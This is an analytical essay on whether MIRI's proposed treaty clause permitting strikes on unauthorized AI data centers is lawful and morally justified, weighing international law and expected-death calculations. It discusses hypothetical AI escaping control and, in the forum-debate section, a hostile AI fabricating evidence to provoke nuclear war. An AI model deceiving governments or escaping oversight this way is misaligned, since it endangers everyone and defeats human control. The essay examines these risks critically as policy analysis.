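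The ban on threats matters too, because MIRI's plan depends on deterrence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ reasoned that a state may not threaten force that it could not lawfully use. If a strike on a rogue data center would be illegal, announcing that a state is ready to carry it out, as Yudkowsky and MIRI recommend, would probably be illegal too.

The Charter's ban on force has two accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. A state acting in self-defense must report its actions to the council immediately. MIRI's draft would allow attackers to delay their public statement until "security permits," but they would still have to make that report to the council.

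### How close the danger must be

The classic test for striking first comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In December 1837, a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. In 1841, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." It also had to show that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

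An unfinished cluster fails Webster's test, because other states still have months to withhold chips, impose sanctions or negotiate. A training run in progress comes closer to meeting it, since a large cluster could pass MIRI's limit in little more than a day. But completing a training run is not itself an attack, because somebody still has to use the model and, on Yudkowsky's theory, the system then has to escape control and turn on people.

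Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter allows a state to use force before it is attacked. The British scholar Ian Brownlie argued in 1963 that a state must wait until an attack begins. Derek Bowett, another British scholar, had argued in 1958 that the Charter preserved an older right to act against an imminent attack. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, took the restrictive view in 2005 and opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51.

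Many Western governments accept Bowett's position, and so did a panel that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had asked to review collective security. In 2004 the panel concluded that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it. A state that fears a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive action. By that standard, a government worried about a half-built data center should go to the council.

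The Bush administration went further in the 2002 US National Security Strategy. It wanted to adapt the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning, and it claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. John Yoo, a lawyer who had served in that administration, argued in 2003 that the greater the possible harm, the less imminent an attack has to be. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone could use Yoo's argument to justify a strike years ahead. But Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised his government in 2003 that international law does not permit force against threats that are not imminent, and most states agree with him.

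Britain later adopted a more flexible test of imminence. In 2017 Goldsmith's successor Jeremy Wright endorsed a list of factors that the former Foreign Office lawyer Daniel Bethlehem had proposed in 2012, and Australia followed. Under this test, a government should consider how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it with less harm. The last two factors would favor a strike on a cluster that was about to train a superintelligence. The factor concerning past armed activity would count against a strike, since the cluster's owner may never have attacked anyone, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about the probability. Bethlehem also wrote his list to address terrorist groups, whose wish to attack was not in doubt.

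The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts under the American scholar Michael Schmitt, contains the reading of self-defence most useful to MIRI. Most of the experts thought that a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is some way off. That standard fits an AI system that bombs can stop only before its training ends. But the experts also required the other side to be clearly committed to launching an armed attack, and a company that trains a model in the hope of curing diseases or making money is not committed to attacking anyone.

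### Whether a dangerous machine can be an armed attack

In Yudkowsky's view, the builders of an AI could kill everyone even with the best intentions, so it matters whether an "armed attack" has to be deliberate.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, it held that sending armed bands across a border could qualify but that supplying rebels with weapons did not. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it noted the lack of evidence that Iran had aimed its mines specifically at the United States. The remark suggests that intention matters, although scholars dispute how broadly to apply it.

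The majority of the Tallinn experts took the opposite view for cyber operations. They thought that if a state spied on a foreign network and unexpectedly caused enormous damage, its operation could be an armed attack because of its scale and effects. A defender of strikes could extend this to AI. If a government released a system that killed millions of people abroad, the victims' governments would be unlikely to care whether the programmers had intended harm, and the release could be treated as an armed attack.

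Even on that view, a training run is hard to describe as an attack, because it takes place inside one country and has not yet done anything to another. When the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across much of Europe, European governments did not treat it as an armed attack or claim a right to bomb the Soviet Union's other reactors of the same design. Most lawyers would expect a state in their position to demand safety measures and compensation.

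A better legal analogy for an accidental danger is the plea of *necessity*, in which a state admits breaking a rule but argues that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cites Britain's 1967 bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* as an example. The Liberian tanker had run aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and begun to spill its oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

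The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that a peril in the distant future can count as imminent if it is certain to come. Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube for fear of environmental damage, and the court rejected its plea of necessity because the damage was too uncertain. A state worried about superintelligence would have the same difficulty proving that the harm is certain. It would also face a bigger obstacle, since necessity cannot excuse the breach of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. The International Law Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms, and bombing a building in another country is far more likely to breach that ban than bombing an abandoned ship on the open sea.

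Article XII's opening claim of self-defense is weak for most of the strikes the article would allow. The claim is stronger if a government openly plans to use a new system as a weapon and is close to finishing it, but MIRI's draft does not require evidence of such a plan.

### If the Security Council authorizes the strike

The Security Council can authorize force once it finds a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, even if there has been no armed attack and no government is hostile. It has read "threat to the peace" broadly enough to include dangers that nobody intends. In 2014, for example, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could also declare an unlicensed training run to be such a threat.

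A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the United States and China led a coalition, as MIRI proposes, they would hold two of the five vetoes and would have to persuade Russia, Britain and France not to use theirs. The council could also set a deadline. In November 1990 it authorized states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by January 15, 1991, and it could give a government ten days to shut down a cluster in the same way.

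In this case, the council could adopt most of Article XII, including its list of means, its conditions for ending an action, and its bans on regime change and annexation. Those bans might help win votes. Russia and China let the council authorize force in Libya in 2011, then complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians to overthrow the government, and they have been wary of similar resolutions since. The pledge not to retaliate would be almost unnecessary, because a state cannot claim self-defense against force that the council has lawfully authorized.

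The clause that lets a single state act on its own "credible evidence" would have no effect, since the Security Council's resolution would decide who may strike and when. The US-Chinese Executive Council could still review the operation but could not widen the mandate. The United States and China could each veto the resolution, so neither could be targeted without its agreement.

### If the target agreed in advance

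A state may allow foreign forces to operate on its territory, as Iraq did in 2014 when it asked for help against the Islamic State. Consent under MIRI's agreement would be more unusual, because a party would be agreeing years in advance to an attack that its government might oppose when it came.

The nearest modern model is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, which its members adopted in 2000. It gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The members therefore agreed in advance to intervention against their will, but only if the Assembly of heads of state and government approves it. When violence spread in Burundi in 2015, a smaller AU body approved a force of 5,000 troops and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to accept them. Burundi refused, and in January 2016 the Assembly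 declined to send the troops.

MIRI's Article XII is closer to the Treaty of Guarantee that Cyprus signed with Britain, Greece and Turkey when it became independent in 1960. If anyone broke the agreed constitutional order, the three guarantors were to consult. If they could not act together, the treaty's Article IV reserved to each the right "to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. Like MIRI's draft, the treaty let one state act alone and limited what that state could aim to do.

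In July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Greece overthrew the president of Cyprus. Turkey invaded five days later, citing Article IV. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkey attacked again and took more than a third of the island, and its troops are still there. Cyprus has argued that "action" never meant military force and that the Charter would override the clause if it did. No court has settled the question. Whichever side was right, Turkey did not withdraw its troops despite the "sole aim" limit. The ban on permanent occupation in MIRI's draft is more explicit, but it too would depend on the attacker's willingness to obey.

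Scholars disagree about whether advance consent is valid. The law professor Oona Hathaway and her colleagues argued in *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* (2013) that a state can agree by treaty to future intervention against atrocities on its territory. On this view, the intervention does not violate the ban on force because the state has accepted it. Others reply that the state must still consent when the strike happens. The ICJ gave them some support in 2005, when it held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time and without formality. But Congo had not bound itself by a treaty with a clause like MIRI's.

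If a government can withdraw its consent, doing so breaks the AI agreement, but that breach alone does not entitle the other parties to bomb it. They could respond with *countermeasures*, normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state honor its obligations. These can include freezing assets or suspending trade commitments, but not force.

For a party to the treaty, the limits on training, the inspections, the chip registers and the sanctions would all be valid, as would a remote switch that the party had allowed others to install. The right to bomb would be open to serious dispute. The promise not to retaliate would hold for sanctions, but it could not bind the Security Council, which could still condemn a strike as aggression. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a UN member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty.

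Article XV of the draft would keep a former party exposed to strikes, but that party's consent to them would end when its twelve months' notice of withdrawal ran out. After that, the other parties would need the same legal grounds to strike it as to strike a country that never joined.

### If the target never joined

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The United States has not ratified the convention, but it accepts many of its provisions as customary law, and the rule in Article 34 predates the convention. A country that stays out of the AI treaty therefore has no duty to respect the treaty's limit on training.

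If no party may bomb a non-party on its own, the parties also cannot gain that right by signing a treaty among themselves. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. A clause that authorized aggressive force against non-parties would clearly conflict with such a norm.

If the strike clause conflicted with a peremptory norm, MIRI's entire treaty would be void, because Article 44 of the convention does not let a court remove only the offending clause. A clause that its drafters meant as a last resort could thus also destroy the legal basis for the inspections and the compute moratorium.

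A court would probably look for a way to uphold the treaty. It could read Article XII's claim of self-defense as a limit, permitting force only where Article 51 of the UN Charter already does. Article XII would then give states no right to use force that they don't already have. MIRI could remove the risk to the treaty by adding a sentence that makes every Protective Action subject to the Charter, but this would rule out most of the strikes the article is meant to threaten.

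The coalition could still refuse to sell chips to a non-party, close its markets to it, and forbid its own citizens to help it. States may generally choose whom they trade with, unless they have promised otherwise. The coalition could also urge the Security Council to adopt rules binding on all states, as in Resolution 1540. But the standing right to attack a non-party is not legally valid. Neither is the duty in Article I to assist, or at least not impede, such an attack, because helping another state use unlawful force is itself unlawful.

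Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal included strikes on countries outside the treaty, and this part of it has the least legal support. The customary law of self-defense could change if many states accepted such strikes over time, but so far they have not. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

### When a data center is a lawful target

Even a state permitted to use force must follow the law of armed conflict, a separate body of rules that governs each attack, including what may be bombed. These rules bind the aggressor and the victim equally. They apply as soon as one state engages in hostilities with another, so they would cover the first missile fired at a data center.

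Nobody had much reason to apply those rules to data centers until 2026. On March 1, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third center, in Bahrain, though perhaps by accident. The Intercept (2026) called the Iranian attack the first deliberate one on private data centers in military history. On March 11, a missile apparently fired by American or Israeli forces struck the data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to Georgia Tech.

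A second series of strikes on data centers came in October, during the war in Ukraine. After Russia struck Ukrainian data centers, Ukraine attacked three belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The first, in the town of Sasovo, held two of Yandex's supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026) reports that the center stopped working completely but nobody was hurt. The following week Ukraine hit a center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. That strike was physically close to the air attack on an unfinished data center that Yudkowsky described. But the two countries were already at war, and neither was enforcing a limit on AI.

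The laws of war allow armies to attack military objectives but not civilian objects. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis on Just Security, a New York University law site, applies this test to data centers in the Gulf. A center would qualify if it stored military intelligence or ran an army's AI systems, but not if it only held park rangers' personnel files. A contract between its owner and the military would not be enough by itself.

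By this test, the data center that worries MIRI may well be a civilian object. If a private company is training a general-purpose model there without the army's involvement, the center contributes nothing to military action. A government laboratory building a superintelligence for its armed forces would be different, since intended future use counts as "purpose." But Just Security explains that the contribution must be actual, not speculative, and the attacker must be almost certain of the future military use. A fear that someone might misuse the model, or lose control of it, does not meet that standard.

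The danger of extinction has no obvious place in the test for a military objective, which was written for wars between armies. Saving humanity from an accident would be an enormous benefit but not, in the ordinary sense, a military advantage. A coalition could answer that the benefit is military because a superintelligence outside human control would defeat every army on earth. Lawyers have not accepted any such argument, and it would stretch the definition of a military objective to cover any sufficiently dangerous civilian laboratory.

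The rules for doubtful cases also differ. MIRI's draft presumes the worst about unauthorized training, whereas under the prevailing view of the law of armed conflict, an attacker who doubts whether a building serves the military must presume that it is civilian. Iranian state television claimed that Iran had struck the Amazon centers to "identify" their role in supporting the enemy, but Just Security points out that an attacker must establish that role before striking.

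Experts have reached different conclusions about whether the 2026 attacks were legal. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, judged the Iranian strikes to be likely war crimes. According to Just Security, too little was public to decide. Iran later argued that the American military used the centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, citing Politico, reported that Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute in London said the Yandex strikes probably broke the law, while the legal scholar Kubo Mačák said that hosting propaganda bots would not satisfy the two conditions. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions that the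 Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise.

### How the law counts lost services

Most large data centers serve many customers at once, so the same building may serve an army, hospitals, and banks. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, divides such a center into the building with its support systems, the servers, and the data, and assesses whether each is a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that military use of part of an indivisible building makes the whole building a target, and that the attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count them.

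The count matters because of the rule of *proportionality*, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm here means death, injury and damage to objects, including indirect harm that the attacker can foresee, such as the deaths of patients after a hospital loses its records. It does not include inconvenience. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts, which would matter legally only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function is harm in itself, or whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage.

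This leaves out much of what people lost in 2026. The attacks in Russia caused persistent failures in payments, navigation and cloud services, and experts expected repairs to take months or years, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). In September Amazon concluded that it could not recover the data stored only at two of its damaged Gulf centers, the Council on Foreign Relations noted. On a strict reading, a commander could have disregarded both kinds of loss.

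Backup copies reduce the harm to civilians, but they also reduce what the attacker gains. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that backups should not affect whether a data center offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that a backed-up data center remains a possible target, but would count the smaller advantage when weighing proportionality. Destroying a cluster in the middle of a training run wipes out weeks of work if its owner has kept no recent copy of the model elsewhere. If there is a copy, the owner needs only another cluster to continue.

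Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They would have to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if it offered the same advantage with less harm, and under MIRI's draft agreement they would have to try the remote switch first where one existed. The draft protects civilians less than the law does, because it makes their protection subject to "mission requirements." The law requires a commander to call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, even if the mission then fails.

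The defending state also has duties. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians once a war begins. MIRI's draft could increase that risk by gathering chips into declared facilities, where a hospital's AI service might share a building with a cluster that another country was threatening to bomb. The drafters could reduce the risk by requiring separate sites for training and public services.

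### Unlawful and extremist

Without Security Council authorization, most of the strikes that MIRI's draft allows would be illegal under the prevailing reading of the UN Charter, and strikes on states that have not joined the treaty would almost certainly be illegal. Many of the strikes would also hit civilian objects. Anyone who urges governments to carry them out anyway is supporting unlawful force, which is one of the three things "extremist" can mean. This does not apply to someone who wants the council to authorize the strikes or wants states to change the law first.

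But many mainstream politicians have also supported unlawful force. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, without the UN Security Council's permission. An independent commission of experts later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate." A critic who calls Yudkowsky an extremist only because the strikes he proposes would be illegal has to say the same of Bill Clinton, who helped lead the NATO campaign as president, or give another reason for treating them differently.

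Legal approval would not answer every objection to the proposal. The Security Council could vote to bomb a data center beside a crowded city, and the decision might still be reckless. A court ruling on Article 51 also would not settle whether the proposal is extremist in Berger's sense, because his definition does not depend on legality.

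## Weighing the danger against error, war and abuse

The moral argument for striking a data center rests on the size of the possible loss. If a facility might kill everyone on earth, and a few missiles could destroy it at the loss of perhaps a hundred lives, most people who accept any war at all would find it hard to call the strike disproportionate. *The "Bush Doctrine"*, a law review article on whether preventive war can be justified, argues more broadly that the UN Charter tries to reduce violence between states to zero even though force could sometimes prevent a greater harm. People who would use force to stop a massacre abroad already accept much the same reasoning.

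A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in the days after the TIME essay showed that the argument needs numbers. The forum is a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, many of whom worry about AI. *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, by a pseudonymous member, titotal (2023), argued against threatening data centers in nuclear-armed countries. In the comments, Larks made Yudkowsky's point that all law rests on force, and David Mathers objected that this would justify state violence against any threat. Mathers was right that the point would justify too much, because whether a particular strike is justified depends on how large the danger is and how much harm stopping it would do.

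### The argument as an inequality

Counted in expected deaths, a strike does more good than harm if

q × r × L > c + e × W.

On the left, q is the chance that the facility would cause a catastrophe if nobody intervened, r is the chance that a strike would prevent it, and L is the number of people the catastrophe would kill. On the right, c is the number of people the strike itself would kill, e is the chance that the strike would start a war, and W is the number of people the war would kill.

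The figures in this example are illustrative and are not estimates. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a strike that kills 100 people has an even chance of preventing it. If the target has no nuclear weapons, suppose the strike also carries a 5 percent chance of a war that kills 100,000. The expected death toll is then 100 + 5,000 = 5,100. If the target is a nuclear power, suppose a 10 percent chance of a war that kills 2 billion, mostly through famine. The expected death toll rises to about 200 million.

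| Target | q | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Does the strike pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 50% | 2 billion | 5,100 | Yes |
| No nuclear weapons | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 5,100 | Yes |
| No nuclear weapons | 1 in 1 million | 4,000 | 5,100 | No |
| Nuclear-armed | 50% | 2 billion | 200 million | Yes |
| Nuclear-armed | 1% | 40 million | 200 million | No |
| Nuclear-armed | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 200 million | No |

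A strike on the country without nuclear weapons passes the test whenever q is above about 1 in 780,000. For a strike on the nuclear power to pass, q has to exceed 5 percent, roughly 40,000 times as high. A person who thinks the danger is 1 in 10,000 should therefore favor bombing the country without nuclear weapons and strongly oppose bombing the nuclear power.

The strike's direct harm, c, hardly matters against a nuclear power. If the missiles killed 10,000 people instead of 100, the threshold would still be 5 percent. What matters is how q compares with

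(e ÷ r) × (W ÷ L).

With these numbers, the war would kill a quarter as many people as the catastrophe. If the strike were as likely to start the war as to prevent the catastrophe, q would have to exceed 25 percent. If it had a 50 percent chance of starting the war and a 20 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, q would have to exceed 62.5 percent.

Levy, who studies the causes of preventive war, notes that a limited strike can escalate to all-out war if the target responds with force. Even if a coalition plans only one raid on one building, the other government decides how large the war will be.

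The inequality also compares a strike only with doing nothing. With a nuclear-armed target and a q of 10 percent, a strike would, in expectation, save 400 million lives and kill 200 million people, a net gain of 200 million lives. But if a chip embargo had a 40 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe and no chance of starting a war, it would save 320 million lives in expectation, so the strike would be the wrong choice even though it satisfies the inequality.

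### How dangerous one facility is

Most of the disagreement over the TIME essay is about q. titotal granted that the proposal might make sense for someone as sure of catastrophe as Yudkowsky, and did not condemn him for making it. titotal wrote the post for readers who thought catastrophe was much less likely, and in a later comment called the chance that any single cluster would cause the apocalypse minuscule.

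The value of q can be far lower than the overall chance that AI will one day destroy humanity. Someone might put that overall chance at 10 percent and think the disaster equally likely to come from any of a hundred similar clusters. Each cluster would then account for about 0.1 percent, a fiftieth of the level needed to justify striking the nuclear power in the example. The safety margin in MIRI's training limit widens this gap, because even the drafters would expect q to be very small for most runs just over the limit.

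A defender can answer that a strike also discourages other governments from breaking the limit. If the coalition ignores one violation, others may follow, and the danger from all of them belongs on the left side of the inequality. This is a sensible argument for enforcing the limit somehow, but anyone estimating the size of the effect has to guess how governments would react, and a chip embargo or an inspection might discourage them as well.

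titotal also argued that q depends on what the rest of the world does. Governments that feared AI enough to risk a nuclear war over it could spend billions or even trillions of dollars on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The danger should then be lower than it is today. That is a fair point about the world as a whole. It is weaker for the one country that refuses to join, since a government in a hurry might ignore the research.

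### False intelligence and false pretenses

A government considering a strike has to ask whether its spies are right about what the target contains. If they are wrong, the strike prevents nothing but can still start a war.

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 over weapons of mass destruction. In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban observed that Iraq had evidently had no large arsenal of them, and he accused American leaders of making the case in bad faith. He treated the error and the bad faith as separate failures, since leaders can honestly act on wrong intelligence or dishonestly exaggerate a threat that turns out to be real.

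In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, the political scientist Silverstone describes the Iraq war as preventive, driven by worry about what a rival might do years later. Intelligence services can photograph an army massing on a border, but forecasting is much harder for them. For AI, they would have to predict both what a building contains and what a future model would do.

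Even good analysts make many false accusations when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose a coalition investigates 1,000 suspicious buildings, of which 5 hide a prohibited cluster. Its analysts recognize 90 percent of the hidden clusters and wrongly flag 2 percent of the innocent buildings. They would find four or five real clusters and accuse about twenty innocent owners, so fewer than one accusation in five would be correct. Before bombing a nuclear power on such evidence, the coalition would need to believe that a real cluster had about a 27 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of the 5 percent that would be enough if it were certain of the target. Inspectors could clear up most of the mistakes, but a country outside the treaty has not agreed to admit them.

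Somebody might also fabricate the evidence. titotal suggested that a hostile AI could run a disinformation campaign about nonexistent clusters in Russia to get the coalition to start a nuclear war. RobertM, another forum member, replied that if such an AI already existed, humanity would be all but doomed anyway, and that a nuclear war would greatly harm the AI. Daniel_Eth doubted that a machine able to outwit all of humanity would need a nuclear war. Their replies make the AI plot look unlikely, but a government that wanted its rival bombed could also try faking evidence.

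Bad faith is harder to include in the inequality, because it applies to a single strike by someone who is trying to get the answer right. A treaty leaves the decision to governments that may not be trying to get it right. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, expects even a well-drafted doctrine of preventive war to be misapplied regularly, since most people in most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. Some governments would use the doctrine as cover for aggression.

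McMahan's remedy is to ask for conditions that a government would accept if others applied them to it. The Bush administration's case against Iraq failed this test. The administration cited weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and bellicose rhetoric, and critics pointed out that all three were true of the United States. A limit on compute does better because it is a number that applies to everyone. But MIRI's draft lets each party judge its own evidence that somebody has crossed the limit, which restores much of the discretion that the number removed. Daniel_Eth, who defended the use of force against holdouts, conceded that governments have used false claims about weapons to excuse immoral wars.

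### Strikes that buy only time

The table is based on the assumption that a successful strike prevents the catastrophe for good. Attacks on nuclear programs have more often delayed them than ended them, and the length of the delays is disputed.

Delaying a catastrophe has some value even if nobody uses the extra time, because everyone lives a little longer. Suppose that a strike on the nuclear-armed target, with a q of 10 percent, is certain to postpone the catastrophe by two years but does nothing else. Eight billion people would each have a 10 percent chance of gaining two years, for an expected total of 1.6 billion years of life. If the average person has forty years left, the 200 million expected deaths from the war would take away about 7 billion years, even after allowing for people whom the postponed catastrophe would have killed anyway. A strike with an even chance of permanently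 preventing the same catastrophe would be expected to save more lives than it took.

The case for a delaying strike therefore depends on what people do with the delay. If researchers might learn to build the systems safely in that time, r is the chance that they finish. If each strike gained two years, a coalition would have to strike fifteen times to gain the thirty years that Yudkowsky thinks researchers may need. If all fifteen strikes were on nuclear powers, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 79 percent.

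### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

So far L has included only people now alive. Some philosophers would also count everyone who could be born if humanity survived. Suppose that makes 10 million billion people. A 1 in 10 million chance that a facility would end humanity would then justify a strike on the nuclear power, since the strike would save an expected 500 million lives at the loss of 200 million. By this reasoning, almost any frightening story that nobody could rule out would justify almost any war.

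In 2007 Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging," after an imaginary robber who has no gun but threatens such enormous harm that his victim pays even though the threat is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky's argument for strikes does not depend on tiny probabilities, so Andreessen's complaint about arguing from what nobody can rule out applies better to someone who considers extinction very unlikely and supports the airstrikes anyway.

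Counting future people on both sides removes much of the difficulty. If the nuclear war also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, its expected harm would become astronomical too, and q would have to exceed 1 in 5,000. The huge numbers cancel out, leaving a comparison between two risks of extinction. A planner who counts future people only when assessing AI biases that comparison.

One in 5,000 is still a thin reason to risk a nuclear war, so a government might also refuse to act below some minimum probability. Luban considers such a threshold, say 80 percent, and shows how easily a government could get around it by adding up small risks. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of an attack at some point passes 80 percent after

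log(1 − 0.8) ÷ log(1 − 0.1) ≈ 15.3 years.

Luban thinks it would be absurd to call that attack imminent. A rival with a 10 percent chance of attacking probably doesn't intend to, and the remaining risk comes from accidents or changes of mind. He therefore wants a government to consider the rival's history, policy and likely intentions as well as the probability. Applied to AI, this approach leaves out the catastrophe Yudkowsky worries about, which nobody would intend.

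### What Walzer and Luban allow

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, first published in 1977, is the usual starting point for philosophers who write about preventive war. Walzer rejects "any attack that is merely preventive in character." He argues that soldiers who may someday be a danger have done nothing wrong yet, and that an army that attacks them kills people engaged in legitimate activities. He also doubts that anyone could calculate the consequences, because a government would have to know how all the wars it fought and all the wars it avoided would have turned out.

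But Walzer allows states to strike before an attack is imminent, at the point of "sufficient threat." They reach that point when an enemy clearly intends to injure them and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would greatly magnify the risk. His example is the Six Day War of 1967. That May, Egypt expelled a UN force from the Sinai, massed troops there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be the destruction of Israel. Israel attacked on June 5. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not plan to start the war, yet he considers the Israeli strike clearly legitimate.

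A rogue data center meets some of Walzer's conditions. Waiting could make the danger much worse, and a half-built cluster is a form of active preparation. Yudkowsky could also quote Walzer's remark that "there are threats with which no nation can be expected to live." But Walzer also requires an intent to injure, which raises the same difficulty as the law of self-defense, and only a government that meant to use superintelligence against its rivals would clearly meet that condition.

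He does give treaty drafters some help. He writes that the ordinary preparations of an arms race are not a threat unless they break a formally or tacitly agreed limit. By that standard, a party to the treaty that exceeded the compute limit would give the others a better reason for alarm than a country that had never accepted the limit.

Luban objects to a general right of preventive war because of its consequences. It would permit too many wars, and it would rest on judgments that reasonable people disagree about and that leaders make badly when they are frightened. It would also make rivals legitimate targets for each other, since each could attack to prevent the other's attack. He considers these objections stronger than the one about bad faith because they hold even if every government is honest.

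He makes an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favors violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to threaten others. Hitler's Germany is his model. He would allow only the likely victim to attack such a state. This restriction would hardly limit an AI coalition, because all its members would be likely victims of an AI that could kill everyone.

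Requiring hostile intent would greatly limit the use of force. Luban rejects a wider doctrine that would look only at how probable and how destructive a harm is, whatever its source. That doctrine would make a country that knowingly emitted large amounts of greenhouse gas a legitimate target. titotal gave the example of Uganda, which might try to build a medical AI to cure a disease that plagued its people and be threatened with bombing by countries whose treaty it had never signed. Uganda would not be a rogue state by Luban's criteria.

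Luban keeps the exception narrow to avoid countless wars. By the same reasoning, a defender could argue for a rule that covered only a few gigantic clusters, because it might cause very few wars. That argument would be stronger for a treaty with a higher limit than MIRI's. Dipert (2006) also uses game-theory simulations to dispute the prediction that permitting preventive war would lead to more wars. But the results of a simulation depend on the payoffs chosen for the players, so they are modest evidence about real governments.

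McMahan is more open to preventive force than Walzer. He imagines a patient who will soon be paralyzed and learns that an old enemy plans to kill him in the hospital. The police think the patient is delusional, and he has nowhere else to go. McMahan finds it intuitively right for the patient to kill the enemy while he still can. On Yudkowsky's account, humanity is in much the same position. But the enemy in the example is plotting a murder, and McMahan insists that even a prudent attack is just only if the people attacked have done something to lose their protection from attack.

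RobertM's comment on the forum suggests how AI developers might lose their protection from attack without meaning any harm. He wrote that societies do not let people force others to play Russian roulette, and would stop someone who was preparing to do so for some unrelated benefit. This argument is persuasive when applied to executives who went ahead knowing that experts agreed on a 10 percent risk. It does not justify killing the night cleaner at the data center, or the millions of people who would die if the strike led to a nuclear war.

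### A threat stated in advance

The best outcome of a strike clause is that nobody ever uses it. Yudkowsky hopes an early, explicit warning would achieve this, and he blames both world wars on a lack of such clarity. If the threat works, the builders give up and the harms weighed against the danger of AI don't occur.

A threat can therefore be worth making even when the strike would not be worth carrying out. In the example with a nuclear power and a q of 1 percent, striking saves 40 million expected lives and costs 200 million, a net loss of 160 million. Persuading the builders to stop saves 80 million without a shot. If the threat succeeds with probability d, and the coalition strikes whenever it fails, the policy does more good than harm when

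d × 80 million > (1 − d) × 160 million,

which means that it has to work more than two-thirds of the time. The trouble comes if the builders go ahead. The coalition would then do better to back down, and the builders can work that out beforehand.

Philosophers know this problem from nuclear deterrence. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, quotes Walzer's reluctant defense of American nuclear policy during the Cold War: "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it." The threat seemed defensible to Walzer because carrying it out would be so terrible. Yudkowsky, who is stricter, wrote on Twitter that he sees little moral difference between using force and threatening it without then needing to use it. By that standard, a coalition may threaten only strikes it would be right to carry out, so in this example it could not threaten the nuclear power at all.

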